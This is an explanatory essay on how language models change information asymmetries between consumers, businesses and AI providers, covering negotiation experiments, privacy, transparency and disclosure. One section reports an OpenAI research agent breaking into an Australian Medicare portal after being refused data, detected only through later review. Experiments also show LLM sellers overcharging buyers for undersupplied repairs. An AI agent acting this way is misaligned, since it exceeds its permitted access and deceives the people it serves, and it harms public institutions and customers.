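Much of what people say about chatbots in disputes with hospitals, insurers, landlords and employers comes from individual stories. In a typical story, a patient pastes a hospital bill into a chatbot, the chatbot finds a duplicate charge, and the hospital removes it. Such a story can be true without showing how much the chatbot mattered. Suppose 1,000 patients dispute their bills with a chatbot's help and 400 get a reduction. If 350 of them would have got one by writing their own letter, only 50 owe their reduction to the chatbot, but all 400 can tell a success story. The 600 who got no reduction have less reason to tell theirs.

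The public tracker of invented citations in court filings counts only failures, so it can't show how often chatbots help people win. Counting filings can't show this either, since people can file more cases without winning more. The share of cases won can also mislead. Suppose 100 tenants a year sue for their deposits and 60 win, but with chatbots 200 sue and 90 win. The success rate drops from 60% to 45%, yet 30 more tenants get their money back. To measure the effect of chatbots, a researcher would need to follow everyone with a possible claim, including those who never sue, and ideally offer the chatbot to some of them at random.

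Until there are results of that kind, the older field studies are the best guide to which disputes a chatbot can help with. Pointing out a duplicate charge on a hospital bill should often work, because the complaint is specific and easy to verify, like the request to replace a particular computer part. A complaint that the whole bill seems too high is closer to the vague diagnosis. A patient whose insurer refuses a claim can't usually take it to another insurer, so she depends on an appeal procedure that requires the insurer to respond. If one exists, a chatbot could make a large difference by finding the right clause and the deadline.

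Pay negotiation is most like buying a car. Someone who dislikes bargaining may gain from knowing the usual salary, as car buyers did from knowing the invoice price, while a confident negotiator may get as much without knowing it. But the car buyers could go to another dealer. A worker whose skills are useful to only one local employer has no such alternative, so their position is closer to that of the potato farmers.

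## Relative knowledge: when both sides use language models

The car dealers in the American studies had no new service telling them what each buyer would pay. Today a dealer, landlord or employer can use the same chatbot as the person they are negotiating with, or a better one, so a buyer can learn a lot and still pay the same price.

Suppose a dealer and a buyer haggle over a used bicycle. The dealer will accept anything over 40, and the buyer will pay up to 80. Each has a score for how much they know about bicycles, prices and haggling. If their scores are equal, they settle on 60, and each point of difference moves the price by 1 in favour of the side that knows more.

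| What the LLM does | Dealer's score | Buyer's score | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because neither side has one | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Adds 10 points to each score | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| Raises each score by half | 30 | 15 | 75 |
| Does the haggling for both, equally well | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Does the haggling for both, but the dealer has a better model | 50 | 35 | 75 |

The buyer knows more in each of the last four rows than she did without an LLM, but she pays less in only one of them. An LLM that helps everyone equally doesn't change the price, and one that helps people in proportion to what they already know makes her position worse. If the LLM takes over the haggling, the price depends on the quality of her model instead of her own experience.

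Both sides may also end up paying for an LLM that gains them nothing. If it adds 10 points, the price falls to 60 when only the buyer has it and rises to 80 when only the dealer does. Each is better off having it whatever the other does, but once both have it, the price is back at 70.

### A market where Claude did the haggling

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) resembled the last two rows of the table, because software did all the haggling. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office volunteered to let Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how they wanted it to negotiate. Each person then got $100 to spend and an agent, a copy of Claude with instructions based on the interview. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on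 the company's messaging system without checking with the employees.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants did not know that the models differed, or which market was real, until they had filled in a survey. In the real market, which was all-Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in their things and exchanged them.

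In the mixed markets, Opus got better terms. The same seller's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The median price was $12, so each difference is about a fifth of a typical price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

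Anthropic's estimates show how much an item's price depends on the difference between the two sides' models. The table compares the price with what the item would sell for if Haiku acted for both sides.

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku sells | no change | $2.45 lower |
| Opus sells | $2.68 higher | $0.23 higher |

If only one side upgrades to Opus, that side gains about $2.50, but if both do, the price barely changes. The bottom right figure assumes that the two effects can be added together, as Anthropic's method does.

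The participants barely reacted to these differences. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off.

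The survey is too small to establish this. A split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance, but it could also come from a real preference for Opus that 28 people are too few to reveal. Participants also ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales, and someone who got a book she wanted may not care that it cost $2 more. But the survey made the disadvantage easier to notice by showing people their results from all four markets, whereas a real customer sees only the deal her own agent made.

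Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. So the quality of the model mattered more than the owner's tactics, as would be expected if the model had taken over the negotiating. But Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), cited by Anthropic, found that people's characteristics and their instructions to their agents do affect the results. If they are right, a skilled negotiator keeps some of her advantage even when both sides use the same model.

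Anthropic ran the study on its own employees, who volunteered and spent money it gave them. It also sells both models, so it benefits from a finding that the stronger one pays for itself. The price estimates may be too high, because Opus agents may have been better at finding promising deals as well as at haggling. The participants were trading with colleagues, and a company trying to exploit a customer's agent would probably try harder. The direction of the result is still plausible, since it matches earlier simulations in which weaker seller agents lost profit to stronger opponents.

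### When the seller's software knows what is wrong

The buyer and seller of a bicycle can both see roughly what they are trading, but the seller of a credence good, such as a repair, also diagnoses what the buyer needs. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tests what happens when an LLM takes the seller's place in such a market.

Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or big, and having it solved is worth 10 to her. A small treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while a big one costs 6 and solves either. Only the seller can tell whether a buyer's problem is small or big. A buyer who stays away gets 1.6.

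Erlei instructed an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to earn as much as possible for its seller. With no rules to restrain it, it charged 5 and gave everyone the small treatment. A buyer who came to it therefore paid 5 for an even chance of getting 10:

½ × 10 − 5 = 0

On average, a buyer who came gained nothing and would have done better to stay away. About 44% of the buyers came. The table shows the total earnings of a group of four buyers and four sellers.

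| No rules | Buyers who came | Buyers' earnings | Sellers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sellers | 66% | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| LLM sellers | 44% | 3.6 | 5.2 |

If all four buyers had stayed away, they would have earned 6.4 in total. They earned more than that with human sellers because most of those sellers were honest. Only about 30% intended to cheat even one buyer, although the sellers were anonymous and would never meet the buyers again.

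Buyers returned when a rule made sellers liable for solving the problem. They were then as willing to use an LLM seller as a human one, but the LLM usually charged 8, and buyers as a group earned 7.6 from it, compared with 10.1 from human sellers. The one exception was when Erlei gave the LLM records of 300 simulated markets between AIs. It then charged 6, and buyers earned 13.7. An LLM seller can be better for buyers than a human one if it is liable and its price is low enough.

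These sellers could not choose the LLM's aim. In another part of the experiment, people playing sellers could hand their decisions to the LLM and choose its instructions. They could have it maximise their own earnings, maximise their joint earnings with the buyer, or aim for fairness between the two, or they could leave its aim unstated. Most sellers used the LLM, and a small majority of those who did chose instructions that took the buyer into account.

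With no other rules, joint earnings were 52% of the maximum possible when the instructions were hidden and 74% when buyers could see them. The share of buyers who picked a seller with a selfish LLM fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who picked one with an LLM that maximised joint earnings rose from 20% to 58%. Buyers earned 2.9 each instead of 1.7, and sellers earned about the same.

A human mechanic can say he is honest, but he can't show a customer his intentions. An LLM's intentions are partly written in its instructions, so disclosing the instructions could remove an information asymmetry that exists between people. But sellers in this part of the experiment earned the most, 1.9 each, when every LLM was selfish and the buyers didn't know it, so a seller might publish one set of instructions and use another unless somebody checks. The sellers also didn't know that buyers might see their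 choices, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have chosen if they had known.

### The same model on both sides

The buyers in those experiments were people. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) put GPT-5.1 on both sides of the same market. Neither side had a better model, but only the seller's agent saw the diagnosis.

When the agents met only once and there were no rules, the market usually collapsed. The sellers' agents charged too much, and the buyers' agents all stayed away. The buyers' agents took part only when the sellers' agents were told to maximise joint earnings, and those sellers' agents then set prices so low that they lost money. With a liability rule, every buyer took part.

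Erlei and Meub also let the same agents trade for 16 rounds. Prices fell quickly, and from about the fourth round almost all the buyers took part. But sellers' agents with selfish instructions or no particular instructions still nearly always intended to give the small treatment and charge for the big one.

When the sellers were selfish, the buyers earned less if they could recognise individual sellers. Over 16 rounds, the four buyers earned 55 if they could and 160 if they could not. They would have earned 102 by staying away throughout. Recognising sellers should have helped the buyers, because people usually avoid a mechanic who has cheated them. It did help when the sellers had no particular instructions, raising the buyers' earnings from 103 to 184. Erlei and Meub found no consistent benefit from reputation.

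The buyers' agents paid attention to how high a price was but not to what it gave the seller a reason to do. In one version of the market, buyers could see which treatment they received. Sellers with no particular instructions charged about 4 for the small treatment and 7 for the big one. That gave them a profit of 2 on the small treatment and only 1 on the big one, so a buyer should have expected to get the small one whatever her problem was. Her average gain would then be

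½ × 10 − 4 = 1

which is less than the 1.6 for staying away. All the buyers came anyway.

Buyers did benefit in some ways. Compared with an earlier experiment in which people played both roles, prices were lower, more buyers took part, and buyers generally got a larger share of the gains. With better instructions, a buyer's agent might compare profits as well as prices. But a shared model cannot give the buyer a fact that only the seller has. For example, the owner of a broken washing machine can learn a lot about pumps from a chatbot and still not find out whether hers is blocked.

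### When a good letter stops meaning anything

LLMs can also create an information asymmetry. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but may infer it from something that able people find easier to do, which economists call a signal. Suppose a cover letter tailored to a job raises an applicant's chance of earning $100 by 10 percentage points, so the letter is worth $10. A strong programmer who understands the job can write it in 15 minutes, which costs her $5 of her time, while a weak one needs 45 minutes, which costs him $15. Only the strong programmer will write the letter, so an employer who knows nothing about programming can use it to choose between them. If an LLM writes the letter for free, both applicants send one and the employer learns nothing from it.

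Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs, such as building a website, by submitting a price and a short letter. Before LLMs became common, a letter one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting her price by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailored letters also predicted who would complete the job. After LLMs became common, employers valued tailored letters much less, and the letters no longer predicted who would complete the job.

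These comparisons can't show who lost work as a result, because LLMs also changed what programmers could do and which jobs employers posted. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market as it was before LLMs and simulated it without letters. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time writing letters, and employers were less than 1% better off.

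Employers in this simulation lost information but were hardly harmed, because they paid less for the less able workers they hired. Most of the harm fell on able workers, who knew as much about themselves as before but could no longer show it. They also couldn't easily compete on price, because able workers in this market tended to have higher costs. Their position was like that of a good car's owner in Akerlof's market.

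*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses data on more than 5 million applications to study what happened when Freelancer.com introduced its own letter-writing tool in April 2023. After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52%, even for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which. The link between hearing back and a worker's reputation score, based on past jobs on the site, strengthened by 22%.

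However, Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages, whereas the simulation predicted a fall in both. One explanation is that the simulation removed the signal completely, while in reality some of it survived. Another is that the data end about five months after the launch, which may be too soon to show the effect. Employers' use of reputation scores probably made up for some of the lost signal, though Galdin and Silbert estimated that what employers could see of a worker's record explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

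The change hurts newcomers most. A talented programmer with no history on the site could once compete by writing a good letter, but now she needs a record that she can only get by being hired. The site also calculates the reputation score and uses it to rank applicants, so it has taken over some of the applicants' control over what employers see.

### Who gets the better model

Anthropic assigned its stronger model at random, but people usually get a stronger model by paying for it. Freelancer.com offered its letter-writing tool only to members on plans costing at least $8.95 a month. Those members could also send up to 100 applications a month, compared with six for free members. Other applicants could use GPT-4, but that cost $20 a month at the time.

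Karpathy was optimistic in 2025 because money could not buy a dramatically better ChatGPT. Free users have since had access to some very good models, including the GPT-5.1 that Erlei and Meub tested. But Project Deal suggests that a smaller difference between models can also affect prices. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 came from the same company in the same year, yet the choice between them moved prices by about a fifth of the median.

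People in richer countries and people with more education have tended to use chatbots more. Even people who use the same model may get different answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave three leading models factual questions with short descriptions of the person asking. The models answered less accurately when the description suggested little education or poor English.

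Those models are now old, and newer ones may treat such users better. But GPT-5.2 still gave worse financial advice when the requests came from people who knew less about finance. A tenant who writes in a language with little text online will also probably get an answer based on fewer sources, and state media may supply a larger share of them.

There is also good evidence that LLMs help weaker performers most. Yang and Hu (2025), in *LLMs*, found that financial analysts forecast company performance more accurately after LLMs arrived, and that analysts who were less able, less experienced or had fewer resources improved most. Cui and colleagues found that people who had written poorly tailored letters improved most when they used the tool. In the Kenyan trial of a business assistant, however, shop owners who were already doing well tended to gain, while those who were struggling tended to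 do worse.

The difference may lie in how much the user has to judge for herself. A tool that writes a whole letter can make up for a lack of skill, but a business assistant produces many suggestions, and an owner with poor judgement may choose the wrong ones. Skill still mattered a little on Freelancer.com. Most people sent the tool's letters with little or no editing, but better writers spent longer revising theirs, and applicants who revised more were more likely to get the job.

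None of these studies compares a user with her counterparty. An analyst who catches up with better analysts can compete with them more closely, and her clients get better forecasts. A tenant, however, needs to catch up with her landlord's agent, a professional who may have the same tool. LLMs could reduce differences among tenants, and among agents, without narrowing the gap between the two groups.

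Narrowing the gap may not help the people who were behind. Weaker job applicants who send better letters look more like strong ones without being any better at the job, so employers ignore the letters. By contrast, when weaker analysts improve, the market gets more accurate information.

### Stores that shut out the buyer's software

A business that doesn't want to face well-equipped customers can also try to block their software. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for finding the item on Amazon. Amazon argued that Perplexity broke federal and California anti-hacking laws by entering customers' accounts without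 Amazon's permission.

In March 2026, a court in California agreed that Amazon would probably win and temporarily barred the assistant from the store. An appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August because the judges held that the customer was the one using Amazon's computers and the assistant was only her tool, as McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. One judge wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In September the appeals court rejected another Amazon request to keep the assistant out.

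The decision covered only the hacking laws and the facts of this case, and the judges added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and publishes the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, pointed out that this leaves open what Amazon could do to its customers. If the customer counts as the user of Amazon's computers, she may also be responsible for breaking its rules.

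Amazon soon invoked those rules. On 20 September it began to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate the conditions the customers had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity. The new version relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) reports both moves in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

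Some of Amazon's reasons for blocking Muse are unrelated to keeping customers ignorant. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. An agent that gives out a user's home address, as Muse reportedly did in Toronto, is a risk to the store as well as the user. But Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who will control the customer relationship when agents do the shopping.

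Blocking agents is mainly an option for sellers that customers would visit anyway. Suppose a kettle costs 40 at a large store and 36 at a small shop. A shopper whose agent can see both prices will buy from the small shop. If the large store blocks the agent, some shoppers will still go there out of habit and pay 40. Most shoppers would never learn that the small shop sold kettles if it blocked agents. Blocking is also a risk for the large store. If it charged 34, it would lose every customer who relied on an agent, and those customers would pay 2 more at the small shop.

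Dealers who negotiate each price separately have a stronger reason to refuse AI agents. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, interviewed Zach Shefska, the head of CarEdge, which sells AI tools to car buyers. Shefska argued that a dealer who gives a written price to a human customer should need a good reason to withhold it from her agent. He expects competition to push dealers to accept agents, because those who do will win customers from those who don't. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the reasoning is sound where buyers have several dealers within reach.

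Walmart is working on a system that lets approved agents see its stock and make purchases, and Meta and the software company Sierra have announced a common standard for agents to identify themselves. Such systems would address much of Amazon's complaint about security, but sellers would also learn that a customer is using an agent, and possibly which one. Buying online helped minority car buyers partly because dealers could not see who they were. A seller that recognises a weak agent could hold out for a higher price. The Opus agents in effect did this against Haiku, even without being told which model they faced.

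## What AI companies know that their users do not

The company that runs a customer's AI agent may know her budget, her address, why she wants an item and how long she can wait for it, while a store that recognises the agent learns only one fact about her. The argument that LLMs concentrate power requires that providers know such things, that they can profit from them, and that their users have trouble going elsewhere. There is strong evidence that providers know more than anyone else about their users and models, but much less that they use this knowledge against their customers. How easily a customer can leave depends on what she wants to get away from.

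### What a chatbot remembers

Many chatbots write notes about their users and draw on them in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 of these notes from ChatGPT. They recruited 80 users, who requested their own data under European privacy law and gave it to the researchers. ChatGPT had written 96% of the notes without an explicit request to remember something.

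About 28% of the notes contained personal data as the law defines it, and 52% described the user's state of mind, such as a fear of failure, particularly in big career decisions. Only 7% contained data in the law's most protected categories, such as health or religion, but 54% of participants had at least one such note, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not store sensitive information unless the user asked it to.

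These percentages are approximate. The participants were regular users with at least 100 conversations each. An LLM sorted the notes, and on a sample of 100, its classification of personal data matched the researchers' 74% of the time.

Users can read and delete the notes, and 84% of the notes came directly from something the user had said. But in the conversations that produced notes, only about one message in eleven led to one. Dash and colleagues trained other models to write similar notes and found that notes on every message would have revealed more sensitive information. A provider could therefore build a fuller profile from the conversations it already holds.

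How long an AI company keeps users' chats depends on its terms. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, some kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats in training. A user who wanted to know what OpenAI did with her conversations had to read at least six documents.

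According to *Position* (2025), a paper on chatbots and privacy, Google kept Gemini conversations for 18 months by default in autumn 2025. Anthropic kept its users' conversations for five years, or for 30 days if the user had opted out of training. Anthropic had previously asked for consent to training but had just made it the default. Any of these terms may have changed since, and users who agreed to the old ones can object only if they notice the change.

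### What the knowledge is worth

Training a model on a user's chats is different from using those chats to get more money out of that user. The clearest commercial use so far is advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see. Neither Dash and colleagues nor King and colleagues show a provider using chats to set an individual's price, so this part of the argument that language models concentrate power rests on what providers could do.

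AI companies could gain a good deal from knowing how much each user would pay. Suppose a company offers a service to 100 people, and serving each person costs it nothing. Fifty of them would pay up to 20 a month and the other fifty up to 12. If the company can't tell them apart, it earns 1,000 a month by charging 20 and 1,200 by charging 12, so it charges 12, and each person who would have paid 20 gains 8. If users' chats reveal who would pay 20, the company can charge each person their maximum and earn 1,600. The extra 400 comes from the users who gained 8 each when everyone paid 12.

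With different numbers, the same knowledge does no harm. Suppose the keener half would pay 30 and the other half 12. A company that couldn't tell them apart would charge everyone 30, and the other half would go without. A company that could tell them apart would still charge the keener half 30 but offer the others the service for 12. The others would be neither better nor worse off, because the service is worth only 12 to them.

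The company can use what it knows about people to charge them more only if they have no good alternative. If a rival charges everyone 12, nobody will pay 20. The company could also use a person's profile to choose which products to recommend, and slanted recommendations are harder for users to compare between companies than prices are.

### What companies disclose about their models

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on how much they disclose. They check 100 items, such as the main sources of a model's training data, the risks the company considered, and the standing instructions the model receives. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 41 out of 100.

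| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average was 58 a year earlier, but the drop does not measure how much less companies disclosed, because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same and the researchers made several of the others stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for describing its model's abilities in broad terms, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

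There are better signs that companies have become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies that agreed to prepare a report for the researchers fell from 74% to 30%.

IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and companies that do so tend to score higher, perhaps because business customers ask more questions than individual users do. Google, OpenAI and xAI were among six companies that earned no points for basic information about the model itself, such as its size.

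No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model. A model that has already been trained on the questions will score too high, which matters to anyone who trusts a chatbot because of its exam results. But the company may not have measured the overlap either. In that case, the missing information is still a problem for users, but it gives the company no advantage over them.

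Large customers can also lack information about the models they use. The American emergency service that translates text messages bought its system from a software company, which built it on a Microsoft product. Staff told Court and colleagues that Microsoft gave no access to the model or its training data. The researchers tried repeatedly to find out what kind of model it was and were still not certain when they published. A city that wanted to know how well the system handled Nepali would have had to test it.

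Outside testing addresses part of the problem. Researchers can test a model sold to the public without the company's permission, which is how they found that GPT-3.5 described the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Before release, though, the company decides who may test a model. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders test at that stage, and that companies often published too little about their own tests for anyone to repeat them. An evaluator who tests only the finished product also can't see what went wrong during training, or which stronger models the company is using internally.

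### A break-in that Australia heard about late

In June 2026, one such internal system, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government later disclosed that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records.

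Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
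| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security hole |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it |

It seems that nobody knew about the break-in for up to 54 days. OpenAI discovered it only by going back over billions of training and test runs, so this part of the delay came from poor monitoring, not secrecy. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before Australia did. During that time, anyone else who found the same security hole could have used it, and the agency that could have closed it did not know it was there. The government took the last nine days of the delay to pass the news up its own ranks.

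According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A short warning in August, naming the page to check, would have taken OpenAI little effort, even though investigations take time and reporting every suspicion would raise many false alarms. OpenAI wrote in September to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that month and said that Altman did not mention the break-in.

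Knowing about the break-in also let OpenAI control when to disclose it. The released messages show government staff worrying that the company would announce the break-in before they were ready to. Until OpenAI emailed them, the Australian government could not decide what to tell the public or whether OpenAI had broken the law.

### Discoveries too dangerous to publish

Providers with the strongest models can also learn things about the world before anyone else. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently, to weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The mathematics behind these methods is itself at fault, so the weaknesses existed long before anyone found them. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American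 standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers. They had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding which algorithms are affected, how they found the weaknesses and exactly when.

This secrecy is easy to defend. People who protect computer systems mainly need to know that they should move to the new standards, while attackers need to know how the weakness works. The companies announced the need to move but not the method of attack, which gave defenders most of what they need and attackers little. In July, when the danger was smaller, Anthropic had published its results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

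The secrecy still leaves most people worse informed than the two companies and the officials they told. Suppose a small bank has 12 computer systems and uses three older kinds of cryptography, each in four systems. Only one kind is weak, and the bank can replace four systems this year. It would replace all four weak systems if it knew which kind was weak, but only one or two of them on average if it chose at random. Naming the weak kind would help the bank, but it would also tell attackers where to look. Anthropic and OpenAI know what they found and can set their own priorities accordingly. They plan to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, and the critical ones earlier.

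Outsiders also can't judge how serious the problem is. A post on a cryptography blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone can check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers the secret keys. There is no code to run for the December findings. The official warnings were hard to interpret too. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a joint statement with two other agencies on the same day, it said it saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger is real but some way off. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

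Such knowledge is also worth money. Bitcoin depends on a type of mathematics called elliptic curves to prove that an owner authorised a payment, and the companies did not disclose whether their findings affect it. The Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to almost $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Traders were guessing at something that a few employees and officials presumably knew. There is no evidence that those employees or officials traded on it, but Hirshleifer described this situation, in which someone who alone knows the future can profit at other people's expense.

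The advantage may not last. Two companies made the discovery separately, so a third could too, and they pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. In the meantime, companies increasingly decide who may use their models' most dangerous abilities. OpenAI at first limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and in November it restricted a cybersecurity model to vetted users. These limits probably make the public safer, but they also let a private company choose which banks, hospitals and governments can find their own weaknesses first.

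### How easily users can leave

A provider's knowledge gives it less power over people who can switch to a competitor. King and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the six companies they studied had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market, and that ChatGPT had more than half. The market is concentrated, but no company stays ahead for long. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a leading index in November 2026. Anyone unhappy with a chatbot's answers can try several others within minutes.

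Moving everything a chatbot has learned about a user takes time. Suppose another chatbot would be worth $5 a month more to her, but she would need three hours to transfer her documents and explain her circumstances again. If she values her time at $20 an hour, switching costs her $60 and takes a year to pay off. Her current provider can therefore be somewhat worse than its rivals and still keep her. The notes that make a chatbot useful add to this cost. The right to a copy of one's data, which participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used, reduces it, especially if the new chatbot can read the file.

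Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay on how AI affects what people believe, suggests that early systems could also be hard to replace with better ones because people have come to trust them. This is a prediction, but it fits the evidence that laypeople have trouble telling better medical answers from worse ones, since users can't choose the more accurate chatbot if they can't tell which one it is.

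Competition also protects users only where the companies differ. Someone who left ChatGPT in 2025 because it trained on her chats would have found that the other five companies also trained on chats by default. She could have opted out at most of them, but she could have done that at ChatGPT without switching.

Users can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A user who runs one on her own computer doesn't have to send her conversations to anyone, and no company can change the model's instructions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. In September, open models took fifth to eighth place on the index that Fable later led. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the research group Epoch AI also puts the gap at four months. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so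 many people use them through a hosting company, which can see their chats.

Downloading a model can keep a user's private information from its developer, but it does not tell her how the developer made the model. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both release open models, scored only 32 and 26 on the transparency index.

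A four-month lag hardly matters to a tenant with a question about her deposit, because a model that is four months behind can still read a lease well. It matters much more for finding weaknesses in cryptography, where whoever finds one first can decide whom to warn. The models that found those weaknesses were also unreleased, so open models were more than four months behind them.

### Whether chatbots use up their own sources

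Users would also find it harder to leave if the alternatives to chatbots declined. When a programmer asks a question on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, anyone who later has the same problem can read the answers. If she asks a chatbot, the exchange stays with the provider instead of becoming public. The provider may also learn whether the answer worked, because she will come back if it didn't.

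Stack Overflow has received far fewer questions since ChatGPT appeared, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has reported fewer human visits. The fall in questions overstates the loss of knowledge, because many questions repeated old ones. Activity on Stack Overflow was also declining before ChatGPT. Fewer visits threaten Wikipedia more indirectly, because the articles remain but the site recruits its volunteer editors and donors from its readers.

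Acemoglu and two co-authors have modelled how relying on AI advice could lead to what they call knowledge collapse. When people work something out for their own purposes, they also add a little to what everyone knows. Good advice from an AI lets them skip that work, so each person benefits now, but shared knowledge may shrink until everyone is worse off.

Suppose 100 programmers each save half an hour by asking a chatbot instead of writing a public post, or 50 hours in total. Each post would have saved five later readers ten minutes each, so the 100 posts would have saved readers about 83 hours. If the chatbot can answer those readers too, as it usually can when the problem is old, nothing is lost. But with new software, there may be no posts for the model to learn from, and then the readers lose more time than the programmers saved.

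Providers have a reason to prevent this, since their models need fresh text. Some now pay publishers for it, as King and colleagues note, while a growing number of websites block the programs that collect text for free. Payment helps sources survive but favours companies that can afford it over smaller rivals and open projects. Each provider would rather have the others pay for a site like Wikipedia, which all of them can use for free.

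### What the disclosure laws reveal

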